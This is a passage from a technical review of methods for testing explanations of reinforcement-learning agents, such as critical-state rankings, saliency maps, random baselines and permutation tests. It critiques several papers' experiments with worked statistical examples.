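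For every method, the fidelity test in *RICE* slides a window of the same fixed length along the episode and picks the position with the highest average importance. The control, which Cheng and colleagues call a random explanation, picks a visited state at random as the critical one. In this version of the test, that amounts to placing the window at random.

Both mask networks had higher fidelity scores than the random explanation in all eight applications, which included simulated robots, driving and network defence. The two networks scored about the same. The researchers again plot the scores without giving the numbers, so the size of the lead is uncertain, but its direction is evidence that StateMask's ranking contains real information about where random actions do harm.

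### Retraining from critical states

RICE uses the rankings to choose where training episodes begin. With a set probability, it runs the agent through an episode, finds the most important state and starts a new episode there. Otherwise the episode starts as usual. The agent then continues training with PPO, a common learning algorithm, and receives a bonus for reaching unfamiliar states.

The table shows the reward before and after retraining. "Ordinary training" means continued PPO training without special starting states or a bonus. The last column gives the improvement with random states as a share of the improvement with the mask network's states.

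| Task | Before | Ordinary training | RICE, random states | RICE, mask network | Random as a share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,559 | 3,639 | 3,649 | 3,664 | 86% |
| Walker2d | 3,769 | 3,966 | 3,970 | 3,983 | 94% |
| Reacher | −5.79 | −3.04 | −3.11 | −2.66 | 86% |
| HalfCheetah | 2,024 | 2,133 | 2,132 | 2,139 | 94% |
| Selfish mining | 14.36 | 14.93 | 15.09 | 16.56 | 33% |
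| Network defence | −23.64 | −23.58 | −25.94 | −20.02 | none |
| Driving | 10.30 | 13.37 | 11.72 | 17.03 | 21% |
| Malware | 42.2 | 49.3 | 48.6 | 57.5 | 42% |

In the four robot tasks at the top, random states produced 86 to 94% of the gain, so the choice of state contributed little. The choice mattered much more in the other four tasks. Random starting states made the network-defence agent worse than before. The result for the malware task, where the agent learns to disguise malicious files, is less certain because the difference is only 8.9 points and the standard deviations are 7.6 and 8.7.

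The small differences in the robot tasks may still be real. Cheng and colleagues also tried two other explanation methods on these tasks, AIRS and Integrated Gradients. The mask network came first in all four tasks, followed by AIRS, Integrated Gradients and random states, and chance would rarely produce the same order four times.

However, random states were a weak control in five of the eight tasks. They did worse than ordinary training there, so a method could beat them without improving on ordinary training. The mask network beat both in every task.

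The size of a gain also depends heavily on the retraining procedure. *StateMask* used a simpler procedure than RICE, starting every episode from a critical state. With the same mask network choosing the states, this procedure lowered the driving agent's reward from 10.30 to 7.62, while RICE raised it to 17.03. A malware experiment suggests that the simpler procedure does worse because the agent learns little beyond handling the critical states. After retraining only from those states, the agent evaded detection 50.8% of the time when it started from one of them, but 36.2% of the time from a normal start.

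Even a clear gain over random states doesn't show that the states were critical, because retraining measures where the policy can improve rather than how much depends on its current decisions. Cheng and colleagues point out that an agent may already take the best action in a critical state, so more practice there would be of little use. A state of modest importance may also be a good place to train if the agent keeps making the same mistake there.

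The paper also gives a theoretical argument that critical states should beat random ones, which assumes that a policy with a higher reward always covers the states the best policy would visit better. The paper checks this assumption only for a problem with two states, and it can fail in slightly larger ones. Suppose the best route earns 10 points and another earns 5. A policy that takes the best route a tenth of the time and otherwise earns nothing averages 1 point. A policy that always takes the other route earns 5 but never visits the best route. The evidence for choosing critical states over random ones therefore comes from the experiments, not the proof.

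### Several agents learning together

In *MAGIC-MASK*, Maliha and Hougen (2025) extend StateMask to groups of agents that share which states they have already tested. They compare their method with StateMask, EDGE, LazyMDP and state value, but not with random or uniform selection. They test the rankings by disturbing the agent's actions at the critical steps and measuring how far the reward falls.

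| Environment | MAGIC-MASK | StateMask | LazyMDP | EDGE | State value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connect 4 | 16.2% | 11.6% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 10.3% |
| Pong | 15.1% | 12.4% | 11.2% | 13.1% | 10.5% |
| DouDizhu | 15.7% | 11.9% | 14.7% | 13.4% | 10.1% |
| Highway driving | 15.0% | 12.1% | 11.8% | 13.2% | 10.2% |

The drops are all between 10 and 17%. Without a baseline that disturbs the agent at randomly chosen steps, we can't tell how much of each drop would occur whichever steps were chosen. Each method also picks its own critical steps, so one method could cause a larger drop just by marking more steps.

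Maliha and Hougen are inconsistent about what a good result would be. They explain that a larger drop means a method has found more important steps, but they also say that MAGIC-MASK has the "smallest degradation" and present its results as a sign of robustness. In their own figures, its drop is the largest in every environment.

MAGIC-MASK also changes how the agents learn, so its rankings and those of its rivals describe different policies. A difference in the drop could therefore come from the policy instead of the explanation. Some of the rivals' other results are also identical across games, including the measure of how much the disturbances changed each rival's behaviour. It has the same value in all four environments, which would be surprising for separate experiments.

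One part of the training objective only pushes the mask network's average output toward 0.5. A network that outputs 0.5 in every state satisfies this perfectly but doesn't show which states matter, so any information about importance has to come from the other parts of the objective. Comparing the learned mask with a random mask of the same average would have been a simple way to check whether they provided it.

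### Critical turns in tool-using language models

A language model that uses software tools also acts in steps, but an episode may have only a few turns. In *Critical-State RL*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) try to find the turn where training would help most. In one task, the user asks for something that needs a tool the model won't have until the next turn. The model should wait on the turn when the user asks (the decision turn) and use the tool on the next (the recovery turn). In another, the tool is available from the start, but the user doesn't give a necessary detail until the recovery turn.

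Differences in reward don't show which turn matters. In one set of runs, the model gave the same kind of polite refusal at every decision turn, yet the reward still varied between 0 and 1 because of what happened later. Chen and colleagues separate the two sources of variation with

$$\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x) = \mathrm{Var}_a\bigl(\mathbb{E}[z \mid x,a]\bigr) + \mathbb{E}_a\bigl[\mathrm{Var}(z \mid x,a)\bigr],$$

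where *x* is the conversation so far, *a* the model's response and *z* a reward for that part of the conversation. The first term on the right measures how much the choice of response matters, and the second measures luck afterwards. To estimate them, the program draws eight responses at the same point and continues the conversation four times from each. It then subtracts the variation that luck alone would produce between the eight averages.

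This is the variance-based measure of critical states, except that common responses count for more than rare ones. Grushin and colleagues object that variance is a poor guide to the harm from random actions, but that matters less here because the aim is to find room for improvement. Chen and colleagues prove that for a small change in the policy, the largest possible gain in *z* grows with the square root of the first term. If the model always gives the same correct response, the term is zero, no matter how much depends on that response.

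The main experiment trained a Gemma 4 model separately on each turn and measured its accuracy on 200 test conversations per task.

| Task | Turn | Variance due to the response | Change in accuracy after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tool | Recovery (selected) | 0.0267 | +14.3 points |
| Missing tool | Decision | 0.0103 | −4.5 points |
| Missing detail | Decision (selected) | 0.0361 | +3.8 points |
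| Missing detail | Recovery | 0.0000 | +1 point |

The method picked the better of the two turns in both tasks, which a coin flip would also do a quarter of the time. Choosing at random would gain an average of 4.9 points in the missing-tool task and 2.4 in the missing-detail task. Always training the recovery turn is a stronger baseline, gaining an average of 7.7 points across the two tasks, compared with 9.1 for the method. A fixed rule can therefore provide most of the method's advantage over a coin flip, although nobody could have known beforehand which fixed rule to use.

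The missing-detail result is also fragile. The two turns differ by 2.8 points, or between five and six conversations out of 200, and each figure for an unselected turn comes from a single training run. Chen and colleagues say this result shows only a direction.

One experiment, in the missing-detail task, did include randomly selected turns. The model received a reward for the whole conversation but was updated only on certain turns. Accuracy stayed close to its starting level whether the model was trained on all the turns, the decision turn, the recovery turn or random ones. Since even the selected turn gave no benefit under this reward, the experiment shows that the type of reward matters, but it doesn't test whether the method chooses turns better than chance. Conversations with ten or more candidate turns would be a much harder test, because a random choice would rarely pick the best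 one.

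## Importance of the input features within a state

An attribution scores every input feature in a single state in an attempt to identify what the agent was reacting to, which can't be learned just from knowing that the moment matters in the episode. For an Atari agent, the resulting saliency map typically covers about 7,000 pixels.

Many methods find the scores by covering part of the image and running the network again. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, describe Occlusion Sensitivity as the most basic of these. It slides a small square across the image and gives the pixels under the square a score equivalent to

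$$S = q(I) - q(I'),$$

where *I* is the original image, *I*′ the image with the square covered, and *q* the network's value for the action the agent originally chose. Other methods calculate a gradient, which is how strongly the output would respond to a tiny change in each pixel.

### Adding and removing features in ranked order

The deletion test starts with the full input and replaces the features with substitute values, highest-ranked first. The insertion test starts with every feature replaced and restores the highest-ranked ones first. In both tests, researchers record the network's output after each change and summarise the resulting curve by the area under it. A good ranking has a small area in the deletion test, because the output falls early, and a large area in the insertion test.

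Suppose a network's output is 10, and four features contribute 5, 3, 1 and 1 to it. Removing a feature subtracts its contribution from the output.

| Order of removal | None removed | One | Two | Three | Four | Area (share of maximum) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest first | 10 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.325 |
| Random, on average | 10 | 7.5 | 5 | 2.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Smallest first | 10 | 9 | 8 | 5 | 0 | 0.675 |

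When contributions add up like this, a random order averages 0.5 regardless of their sizes. Real networks combine features in more complicated ways, and a network may fail as soon as a few pixels are missing, no matter which. Researchers therefore have to run the random order on the same network with the same replacement value, as they do with a random ranking of states.

The same ranking can also score well in one test and poorly in the other. If two sensors both report the agent's position and either is enough to produce the network's output, restoring either one recovers the output, but removing only one has no effect. A ranking that puts one sensor first and the other last therefore gets the best possible score in the insertion test and the worst possible score in the deletion test.

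### Effects on the action and on the return

At the earlier junction, the agent turns left if it sees a road sign and right otherwise. Suppose it now sees the sign, a green light and a cloud, and it waits whenever the light is red. Either turn gives a return of 10, and waiting at a green light gives 6. The test hides a feature by showing the agent the feature's opposite, while the real light stays green.

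| Feature hidden | Action | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Left | 10 |
| Sign | Right | 10 |
| Light | Wait | 6 |
| Cloud | Left | 10 |

A ranking that puts the sign first, the light second and the cloud last gets the best possible result in a deletion test that tracks the action. The action changes after one removal, compared with an average of 1.33 for a random order. The same ranking does no better than chance in a test that tracks the return, because the return falls only after two removals, which is also the average for a random order.

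Most insertion and deletion tests run the network on a single altered image, so they measure the agent's action or its predicted return. To measure the actual return, researchers have to hide the feature and let the agent keep playing. How long they hide it also matters, just as the number of random moves did in Pong.

### Noise features as a second reference

Comparing a ranking with a random order shows whether the ranking as a whole contains information, but not how far down the list that information extends. To find a cut-off, *BASED-XAI* (Hameed, Au-Yeung and colleagues, 2022) adds features that cannot matter. The study used classifiers for tables of data, such as records of loan applicants, not policies.

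The procedure adds four columns of random numbers to the data, trains the classifier on all the columns, calculates attributions and ranks the features. It then replaces the features in ranked order, measures the classifier's performance after each step, and repeats the process in a uniformly random order. The highest-ranked noise column sets the cut-off. A real feature ranked below it has not been shown to be important, because the attribution method scored a column of random numbers higher.

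Ranking above all four noise columns is weaker evidence of a feature's importance than it sounds. A useless feature that behaves just like the noise columns has a one in five chance of doing so, and among ten such features, two would pass on average. Adding more noise columns makes the cut-off stricter, and a significance test would be a more careful way to set it.

Hameed and colleagues measured the quality of each ranking by the area between its curve and the random order's curve. They varied the reference data that the explanation methods used to represent a missing feature. The averages below cover all their datasets, explanation methods and ways of replacing features in the test.

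| Reference data used by the explanation | Separate ranking for each example | One ranking for the whole dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Five most similar examples | 0.037 | 0.087 |
| Median of each feature | 0.081 | 0.109 |
| Sample of training data | 0.195 | 0.111 |
| Examples from the opposite class | 0.229 | 0.112 |

With the most similar examples as the reference, the feature rankings for individual examples were only slightly better than a random order. The choice of reference made much less difference to a single feature ranking for the whole dataset, so a method can identify the generally important features and still explain individual decisions badly.

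Hameed and colleagues also trained a classifier on shuffled labels, which left it no real pattern to learn. If removing features makes the original classifier perform worse than this one, they suspect that the altered inputs are too strange for it to handle. This often happened when they replaced each value with the most distant one possible. The replacement values caused much of the steep fall in the curve, although a steep fall would normally indicate a good explanation.

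Noise features have to be part of a policy's input during training, because adding them to a finished agent would mean changing the network. A trained policy may also react to the noise, for example by using it to choose between two equally good routes. An attribution that gives the noise a high score would then be correct, since the noise did affect the action. Before using the noise as a cut-off for action rankings, researchers should shuffle its values and check that the agent's actions stay the same.

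### The replacement value can decide which method wins

A replacement value stands in for a feature as the default action stands in for a decision, and it affects the results just as much. In a network that calculates 3*x*<sub>1</sub> + *x*<sub>2</sub>, with *x*<sub>1</sub> = 1 and *x*<sub>2</sub> = 5, the gradient method ranks *x*<sub>1</sub> first because its weight is 3 and the other weight is 1. Another common method multiplies each gradient by its input, which gives scores of 3 and 5 and ranks *x*<sub>2</sub> first.

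If the test replaces features with zero, the output falls by 3 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and by 5 for *x*<sub>2</sub>, so gradient times input scores better. If the test instead adds random noise between 0 and 1, the output changes on average by 1.5 for *x*<sub>1</sub> and 0.5 for *x*<sub>2</sub>, so the plain gradient scores better. Both methods describe the network correctly, but the plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in a feature, while gradient times input estimates the effect of setting the feature to zero.

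*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2024) proves a general version of this for linear models. When the deletion test replaces features with zero, the best possible methods include gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and Occlusion. When it adds uniform noise to them instead, the best possible methods are the plain gradient and SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over noisy copies of the input.

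They found the same problem in a large image classifier. When they compared more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 photographs, the ranking in the deletion test changed greatly with the replacement value, such as black, blocks of average colour, random noise or shuffled pixels. A researcher could therefore make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable replacement.

The insertion test ranked the methods more consistently than the deletion test, but 80% of its score came from images unlike anything in the network's training data, because the test starts with an image in which everything is missing. The score therefore depends largely on how soon a method makes the image look normal again. In the deletion test, most of the score came from images that were still fairly ordinary.

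Picard and colleagues want to replace part of an image in a way that removes information without making the image strange, but they found that existing replacements trade one goal off against the other. Using an image generator doesn't solve the problem. If a network recognises huskies by the snow behind them, the generator may replace snow with more snow, or even paint snow over the dog. Picard and colleagues instead search for an image that produces zero activity just before the network's final layer. This gave a better balance, but the image differs between networks, and they tested it only on image classifiers.

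Reporting results for several replacement values is a simpler precaution. Each value should have its own random-order baseline, because the choice of value also affects how quickly the output falls under a useless ranking.

### Randomising the network's weights

Another test needs no replacement value. If an attribution describes what a network has learned, it should change when researchers destroy that learning. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tested this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones. They worked back from the output layer towards the input, comparing the new saliency map with the original after each step. They also randomised each layer on its own.

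The maps from the plain gradient and from GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer, changed substantially. Those from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed, even when the whole network was randomised. In the Integrated Gradients maps, people could still make out the bird from the original photograph after several blocks of layers were randomised, but the rank correlation between the signed scores before and after randomisation fell to about zero almost immediately.

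The failing maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines the objects in an image without using a network. An edge detector is therefore a useful baseline for saliency maps, just as visit frequency is for rankings of states.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that a useless method can pass the test easily. One common measure of similarity between two maps, SSIM, includes the factor

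$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2},$$

where σ<sub>AB</sub> is the covariance between the maps, σ<sub>A</sub>² and σ<sub>B</sub>² are their variances, and *C*<sub>2</sub> is a small constant. If a method draws fresh random noise every time, the covariance is about zero and the measured similarity is close to its minimum. The test then gives the method an excellent score, because its map changed completely when the weights did.

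To calibrate their version of the test, Huber and colleagues compared 100 pairs of random maps on three measures of similarity, including SSIM. The average similarities were between 0.009 and 0.037, so a method that outputs random noise would get a nearly perfect score on this test. It would get only an average score on the insertion test, which is a good reason to use both.

Binder and colleagues also explain why a good method may score badly. Suppose the lower layers of a network discard all information about the grass in a photograph, and researchers randomise only the upper layers. The grass cannot affect the output before or after randomisation, so an accurate map should give it a low score both times, which makes the two maps similar. In networks with connections that skip layers, randomising one layer may barely change the output, and an accurate map should then barely change either.

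This helps explain why the two kinds of test disagree. Guided Backpropagation did worse than the gradient methods when Binder and colleagues randomised weights, but better when they covered parts of the image and measured the effect on the output.

Weight randomisation can rule out a method whose maps stay nearly the same after every layer has been randomised and the network's outputs have changed, because such a method can't show what an agent learned. A method passes if its maps change, but passing rules out very little, and the amount of change shouldn't be used to rank the methods that pass.

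### Saliency maps for Atari agents

Huber and colleagues applied both weight randomisation and the insertion test to policies. They trained agents with DQN, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, on Ms. Pac-Man, Breakout, Frostbite and Space Invaders. Besides Occlusion Sensitivity, they tested four other methods that alter the image:

- Noise Sensitivity blurs small circles.
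- RISE covers the image with many random masks.
- LIME deletes groups of similar neighbouring pixels. The researchers tried three ways of forming the groups, which makes seven variants in all.
- SARFA counts only changes that are specific to the chosen action.

When Huber and colleagues randomised the weights, most of the maps changed as they should. The main exception was Noise Sensitivity, whose maps hardly changed when the output layer did. Its original formula adds up changes in the values of all actions. When they replaced it with one that uses only the chosen action, the maps became much more sensitive to the weights. LIME's maps remained very similar on one of the three measures, probably because LIME used the same groups of pixels each time and the measure picked up their edges.

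For the insertion test, the researchers took 1,000 states from each of four games and restored 84 pixels at a time, about 1.2% of the image. The missing pixels were either black or random shades. The researchers tracked two outputs, the value *Q* of the chosen action and its advantage, *Q*(*s*, *a*) − *V*(*s*). *Q* depends heavily on how good the state is, while the advantage measures how much better the action is than the state's overall value. Two types of missing pixels, two outputs and four games make 16 comparisons for each method.

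Huber and colleagues also ran the test with random saliency maps, which order the features randomly. The seven variants had a higher average than the random map in 54 of 56 comparisons when the missing pixels were black, but in only 21 of 56 when those pixels were random shades. For the advantage in Frostbite and Space Invaders, the random map had the highest average. It led the best variant by only 0.02 in each game, which could easily be chance, but no method showed a benefit over a random order there.

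The results depended on whether a method altered the image in the same way as the test. The table includes two versions that the researchers added after noticing this. It shows how often each method had a higher average than the random map.

| Method and how it altered the image | Test with black pixels | Test with random shades |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion Sensitivity, black | 7 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Occlusion Sensitivity, grey | 1 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
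| SARFA, black | 7 of 8 | 1 of 8 |
| SARFA, blur | 8 of 8 | 8 of 8 |
| RISE | 8 of 8 | 6 of 8 |

Occlusion Sensitivity beat the random map in almost every comparison with one colour of square, but in almost none with another. Huber and colleagues consider RISE the best all-round method in their main experiment. SARFA with blur beat the random map in all 16 comparisons, although some of its leads in the black-pixel test were small. In Frostbite, for example, it scored 0.58 for *Q*, compared with 0.51 for the random map and 5.65 for Occlusion Sensitivity with black squares.

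The black-pixel test may also be too easy. Much of an Atari screen is already black, so restoring those pixels changes nothing, and a random map spends many of its early steps on them. Ranking pixels from brightest to darkest would restore the player, the enemies and the score almost immediately, and would probably beat the random map without using the agent. Huber and colleagues didn't include a brightness ranking or an edge detector, either of which would have been a more demanding baseline.

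Some scores are also suspiciously high. The researchers divided each *Q* value by its value for the full image, so a complete image scores 1. The score of 5.65 in Frostbite suggests that the network gave many incomplete images a much higher value than the original. These higher values improve a method's insertion score, although a method that identified the basis for the agent's original prediction should bring the value back to about 1.

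Huber and colleagues tuned the methods on the insertion test itself, which gave them an advantage over the random map. For each method, they tried thousands of combinations of settings and kept those that did well in the test and took no more than about three seconds per map. The ten states they used for tuning came from the same Ms. Pac-Man recording that they later used for the final test. This could have inflated the methods' lead, but it can't explain why so many of them lost to random maps when the missing pixels were random shades.

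Occlusion Sensitivity did best for *Q* and SARFA did best for the advantage. The researchers noticed that none of the SARFA maps they looked at highlighted the score display, while all the other methods regularly did. The score helps the network predict how well the game is going, but it may be of little use in deciding which way to move. A map that is accurate about the agent's predictions could therefore mislead someone who wants to explain its action.

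### Changing the game instead of the pixels

Covering pixels produces images that the game could never show. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, avoided this by changing the game. To test the conclusions people draw from saliency maps, they used Toybox, a version of some Atari games that lets researchers move objects or edit the score and then draws a normal screen. In 11 papers, they found 46 claims based on such maps, of which 40 offered an explanation of the agent's behaviour and only three came with any further experiment.

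In Breakout, the player knocks bricks out of a wall with a ball, and agents often clear a narrow tunnel through the wall so that the ball can bounce around behind it. Saliency maps highlight the area around the tunnel, which suggests the popular claim that the agent has learned to aim for it. When Atrey and colleagues moved the wall sideways, the tunnel stayed intact but its saliency didn't consistently move with it, becoming weaker when they moved the bricks to the left and stronger when they moved them to the right. Moving the ball and paddle as well didn't restore the original pattern.

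The saliency map may still have been accurate. The agent could have learned to respond to a gap in one particular place, in which case the saliency should change when the gap moves. The experiment is evidence against people's interpretation of the map, which was that the agent understands tunnels in general.

The second experiment used Amidar, a maze game in which the displayed score was often as salient as the player's character. Atrey and colleagues changed the display in four ways:

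- They reset it to zero every 5 to 20 steps.
- They replaced it with a random number every 5 to 20 steps.
- They fixed it at one number for the whole game.
- They started it at 3,000 and made it count down.

Each version ran 50 times for up to 1,000 steps. All four changes affected the agent's reward, often because the agent died early, but the saliency of the score followed nearly the same pattern as before.

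The agent played differently when the score display changed, so the display mattered, as its high saliency on the maps suggested. But the amount of saliency didn't show how much harm a particular change would do. For one type of map, made by hiding whole objects, the correlation between the change in saliency and the change in reward ranged from 0.04 to 0.27.

Atrey and colleagues describe all but one of these four correlations as insignificant, but three of the four have p-values below 0.001 in their table. The relationship is weak, but they can't dismiss it as insignificant. Part of it may come from how they handled early deaths. After the agent died, they set the saliency to zero and held the reward at its last value, so both measures would differ from the original run at the same time.

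In the last experiment, Atrey and colleagues tested whether enemies in Amidar become more salient as they approach the player. With the maps that hide objects, moving an enemy closer or further away had almost no effect on its saliency. With the maps that blur small regions, nearby enemies did tend to be more salient during normal play, with correlations between distance and saliency ranging from −0.19 to −0.32 across all five enemies. Atrey and colleagues report no correlation here either, but their figures don't support this. When they intervened to move the enemies, only one of the five showed a clear relationship, and it was weaker than those found during normal play.

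None of these experiments included a random saliency map or an unrelated change to the screen as a baseline. Moving an object that the agent ignores would have shown how much saliency ordinarily varies. Without that comparison, the change in saliency in the Breakout result is especially difficult to judge.

### More recent tests on policies

Veronese, Zorzi and colleagues (2026) write in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* that researchers still have no agreed way to evaluate explanations of policies. They add that the field relies mostly on user studies, and that recent frameworks for evaluating attributions mainly suit supervised learning, where a model makes one prediction at a time. Their own measures apply to logical rules extracted from a policy, so these measures don't directly test a saliency map.

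Researchers still use insertion and deletion to evaluate explanations of policies. Zuo, Khan and colleagues (2024) use them in *Why the Agent Made that Decision* to evaluate VisionMask, a network that learns to produce a separate saliency map for each action. They compare VisionMask with five other methods, none of which is a random map, on Super Mario Bros., three Atari games, a driving simulator and a 3D shooting game, and report that VisionMask is more faithful to the agent.

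VisionMask also has an advantage like StateMask's in the fidelity test, because its training is very close to what an insertion test measures. During training, it shows the agent only the highlighted pixels, with the game's background everywhere else, and learns which pixels make the agent choose the same action. Zuo and colleagues chose the background as the replacement because it gave the best results. Repeating the test with several other replacement values and a random map for each would show how much of VisionMask's lead depends on that choice.

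With a complete model of the environment, researchers can measure exactly how a feature affects the outcome. *Formally Verifying and Explaining Sepsis Treatment Policies with COOL-MC* does this for a simulated treatment policy based on about 17,000 patient records. The model has 717 states, 25 combinations of fluids and blood-pressure drugs, and 47 patient measurements. The trained policy gives patients a survival probability of 0.8751, the highest possible in this model.

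The policy depended most on the amount of fluid the patient had received in the previous four hours. Removing this feature from the network lowered survival more than removing any other. In 93.4% of states, shuffling its values between states changed the policy's choice of treatment more than shuffling any other feature did. A random ranking of the 47 features would put it first only about 2% of the time. The two tests measure different effects, so their agreement is useful evidence that the feature is important.

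The paper concludes that the policy mostly continues or adjusts the previous dose and makes little use of the patient's condition. But the network could instead be using the previous dose as a label for the patient's whole condition. Each clinical state in the model has a fixed set of 47 measurements, so if the previous dose differs from state to state, the network could use it to identify the state. The policy might still fail with real patients, but for a different reason.

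The removal test also implicitly uses a replacement value, because deleting the connections from one input has exactly the same effect as setting that input to zero. If the data hasn't been rescaled, zero means that the patient received no fluid, so the policy gets false information rather than missing information. Some of the loss in survival could come from the policy choosing actions that would be sensible if the patient really had received no fluid.

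The shuffling test can overstate a feature's importance. In some states several treatments may be equally good, and switching between them counts as a change of action even though survival stays the same. The paper reports no comparison with a random feature order and no test with noise features. Adding a few random measurements to the 47 real ones before training would show how many of the lower-ranked features affect the policy more than noise does.

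## Deciding whether a ranking beats chance

A useless ranking outscores a random one about half the time, so beating a single random ranking proves very little. Researchers need to know how much the scores of random rankings vary and whether the method outscores nearly all of them. They test the null hypothesis that the method's order is unrelated to importance, which would make its ranking just another random ordering of the visited states.

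### The permutation test

Researchers first choose a single number to summarise a restoration curve, such as the reward with 20% of the decisions kept. They compute it for the method's ranking, then shuffle the visited states *B* times and compute it for each shuffled order, with the same default action and number of episodes. If *b* of the shuffled orders do at least as well as the method, the p-value is

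$$p = \frac{b+1}{B+1}.$$

A small p-value means that a useless ranking would rarely do this well. The ones added to the numerator and denominator count the method's own ranking alongside the *B* random ones. Under the null hypothesis, the method's ranking is equally likely to take any of the *B* + 1 places, so it comes first with probability 1/(*B* + 1). With three random rankings, p can't fall below 0.25 however good the method is, while with 99 it can reach 0.01.

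Phipson and Smyth (2010), in *Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero*, criticise genetics studies that report the p-value as *b*/*B* instead of (*b* + 1)/(*B* + 1), where *b* of the *B* shuffles score at least as high as the real data. With 20 shuffles and a 5% cut-off, a useless result passes 9.5% of the time under *b*/*B*. The formula can also give a p-value of zero, which passes any cut-off. If a study ran 1,000 shuffles for each of 30,000 genes, about 30 genes would have a p-value of zero even if none of them mattered.

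Testing a ranking method in many environments raises the same problem on a smaller scale. The Bonferroni correction divides the cut-off by the number of tests, so with 25 environments each p-value must be 0.002 or lower. Reaching a p-value that low takes at least 499 random rankings per environment.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) gives the conditions under which the formula is exact, including that no shuffle duplicates another or the original order. Phipson and Smyth show that if duplicates are possible, the formula slightly overstates the p-value, which makes the test conservative.

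A problem with few states limits how low the p-value can go. In the ten-state example, the three vital states come first in one of every 120 orderings, so even a perfect ranking has a true p-value of 0.0083. With 99 shuffles, at least one would tie with the perfect ranking more than half the time, giving a p-value of 0.02 or more. Listing every ordering avoids the noise from random shuffling. A ranking that needs five decisions has a p-value of 0.083 and fails a 5% test, although it closes most of the gap between random and perfect.

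### Choosing a summary

Which ranking looks better can depend on how the curves are summarised. Suppose an "early" ranking recovers 85% of the reward once a tenth of the decisions are restored, and no more until all of them are. A "late" ranking recovers none of the reward until half of the decisions are restored, then all of it.

| Summary | Early ranking | Late ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Area under the curve (share of maximum) | 0.77 | 0.50 |
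| Decisions needed for 90% of the reward | 100% | 50% |
| Reward with 20% of decisions kept | 85% | 0% |

The number of decisions needed for 90% recovery suits someone who wants a small policy that works. But it ignores performance below that threshold and is undefined for a ranking that never reaches it, though a permutation test can count such a ranking as worse than any that does. The area under the curve is always defined and uses the whole curve, including budgets that nobody would choose in practice. Reward at a fixed budget is the easiest to interpret, but the result depends on the budget chosen.

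Testing only the fixed budget also takes much less computing time. Testing 99 random rankings at ten budgets, with 50 episodes per ranking at each budget, takes 49,500 episodes. Pouget and colleagues needed about half an hour for the 500 or 1,000 runs behind each Atari ranking, so on their machine the full test would take roughly one to two days per game, compared with three to five hours for a single budget.

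Researchers have to choose how to summarize the curve before they see the results. If they ran three independent tests and reported the best result, a useless ranking would pass at the 5% level 14% of the time. Summaries of the same curve are correlated, so the actual rate is lower, but still above 5%. Alternatively, researchers can report the best of several summaries if they also use the best summary for each random ranking.

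### What an error bar covers

Four kinds of variation affect these comparisons, and each answers a different question.

| What varies | What researchers repeat | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes | Run the same pruned policy again | How precise is this reward figure? |
| Random orderings | Shuffle the states again | How well can a useless ranking do? |
| Computed rankings | Collect new mutant runs and rank the states again | Would the method do as well next time? |
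| Trained policies | Train the agent again from a new seed | Does the method work on other policies for this task? |

Confusing the standard deviation of random rankings' scores with the standard error of their average can make a weak result look strong. Suppose random rankings recover 40% of the reward on average, with a standard deviation of 10 points. After 100 random rankings, the standard error of that average is only one point. A method that recovers 45% is then five standard errors above the random average, yet about 31% of random rankings would beat it. The permutation test avoids this mistake because it compares the method with individual random rankings, not with their average.

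Pouget and colleagues print a ± figure beside each result, such as 75 ± 12 for SBFL in Krull, but don't explain in their captions what it measures. It could reflect variation across new test episodes, new rankings or both. It can't reflect variation between trained policies, because they ranked the decisions of only one policy in each environment.

A permutation test has the same limits. It tests only whether one computed ranking for one policy beats chance. Researchers have to recompute the ranking from new runs to make a claim about the method, and train several policies to make a claim about a task. Five policies with 1,000 episodes each still give only five observations of how policies differ.

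### Four formulas against one random order

The test is fair only if the random rankings get every advantage that the method gets. SBFL's published curve takes the best of four formulas at each point, while the random curve has one attempt. In the ten-state example, a random order has a 0.083 chance of including all three vital states in its top five. The best of four independent random orders succeeds with probability

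$$1 - (1 - 0.083)^4 = 0.29.$$

The best of four random orders is a strict control for SBFL because SBFL's formulas are correlated. A method that beats this control has done better than chance, but its ranking may still contain information if it loses.

SBFL's published results pass this severe test when the comparison counts states. If SBFL were no better than random but could use the best of four independent attempts, it would have an 80% chance of beating a single random order in each environment. The chance of it leading in all 19 environments where it recovered 90% of the reward would be 0.8<sup>19</sup>, or 1.4%. The chance of it leading in all 23 environments where it recovered half the reward would be 0.6%.

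The result is different if we count steps. At half the reward, SBFL led in 16 environments, the random ranking led in five, and they tied in two. A method no better than chance, given four independent attempts, would lead in about 17 of the 21 environments that weren't tied, so the number of wins alone is not evidence that SBFL beats chance by this measure. The size of some leads is still evidence, because extra attempts can't explain a gap as large as the one in Krull.

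Researchers could build a more accurate control by shuffling the sets of counts among the states, keeping each set whole, then applying all four formulas to the shuffled counts and taking the best result at each point. The four shuffled rankings would agree with one another exactly as much as the real ones do. Choosing one formula in advance would be simpler.

### Lucky results and separate episodes

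Each point on the published curves is also the best reward measured at or below that budget, so one lucky measurement raises every later point. Suppose a pruned policy's true success rate is 50% at each of ten budgets. With 50 episodes per budget, the standard error is about seven percentage points, and the highest of the ten measurements averages about 61%. If the best of four formulas is taken at each budget and their errors are independent, the highest of the 40 measurements averages about 65%.

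Thresholds have the same weakness. A policy with a true success rate of 80% has a 5% chance of succeeding in at least 90% of 50 episodes. If its true success rate is 80% at each of ten budgets, there is a 39% chance that it appears to reach 90% at one or more of them.

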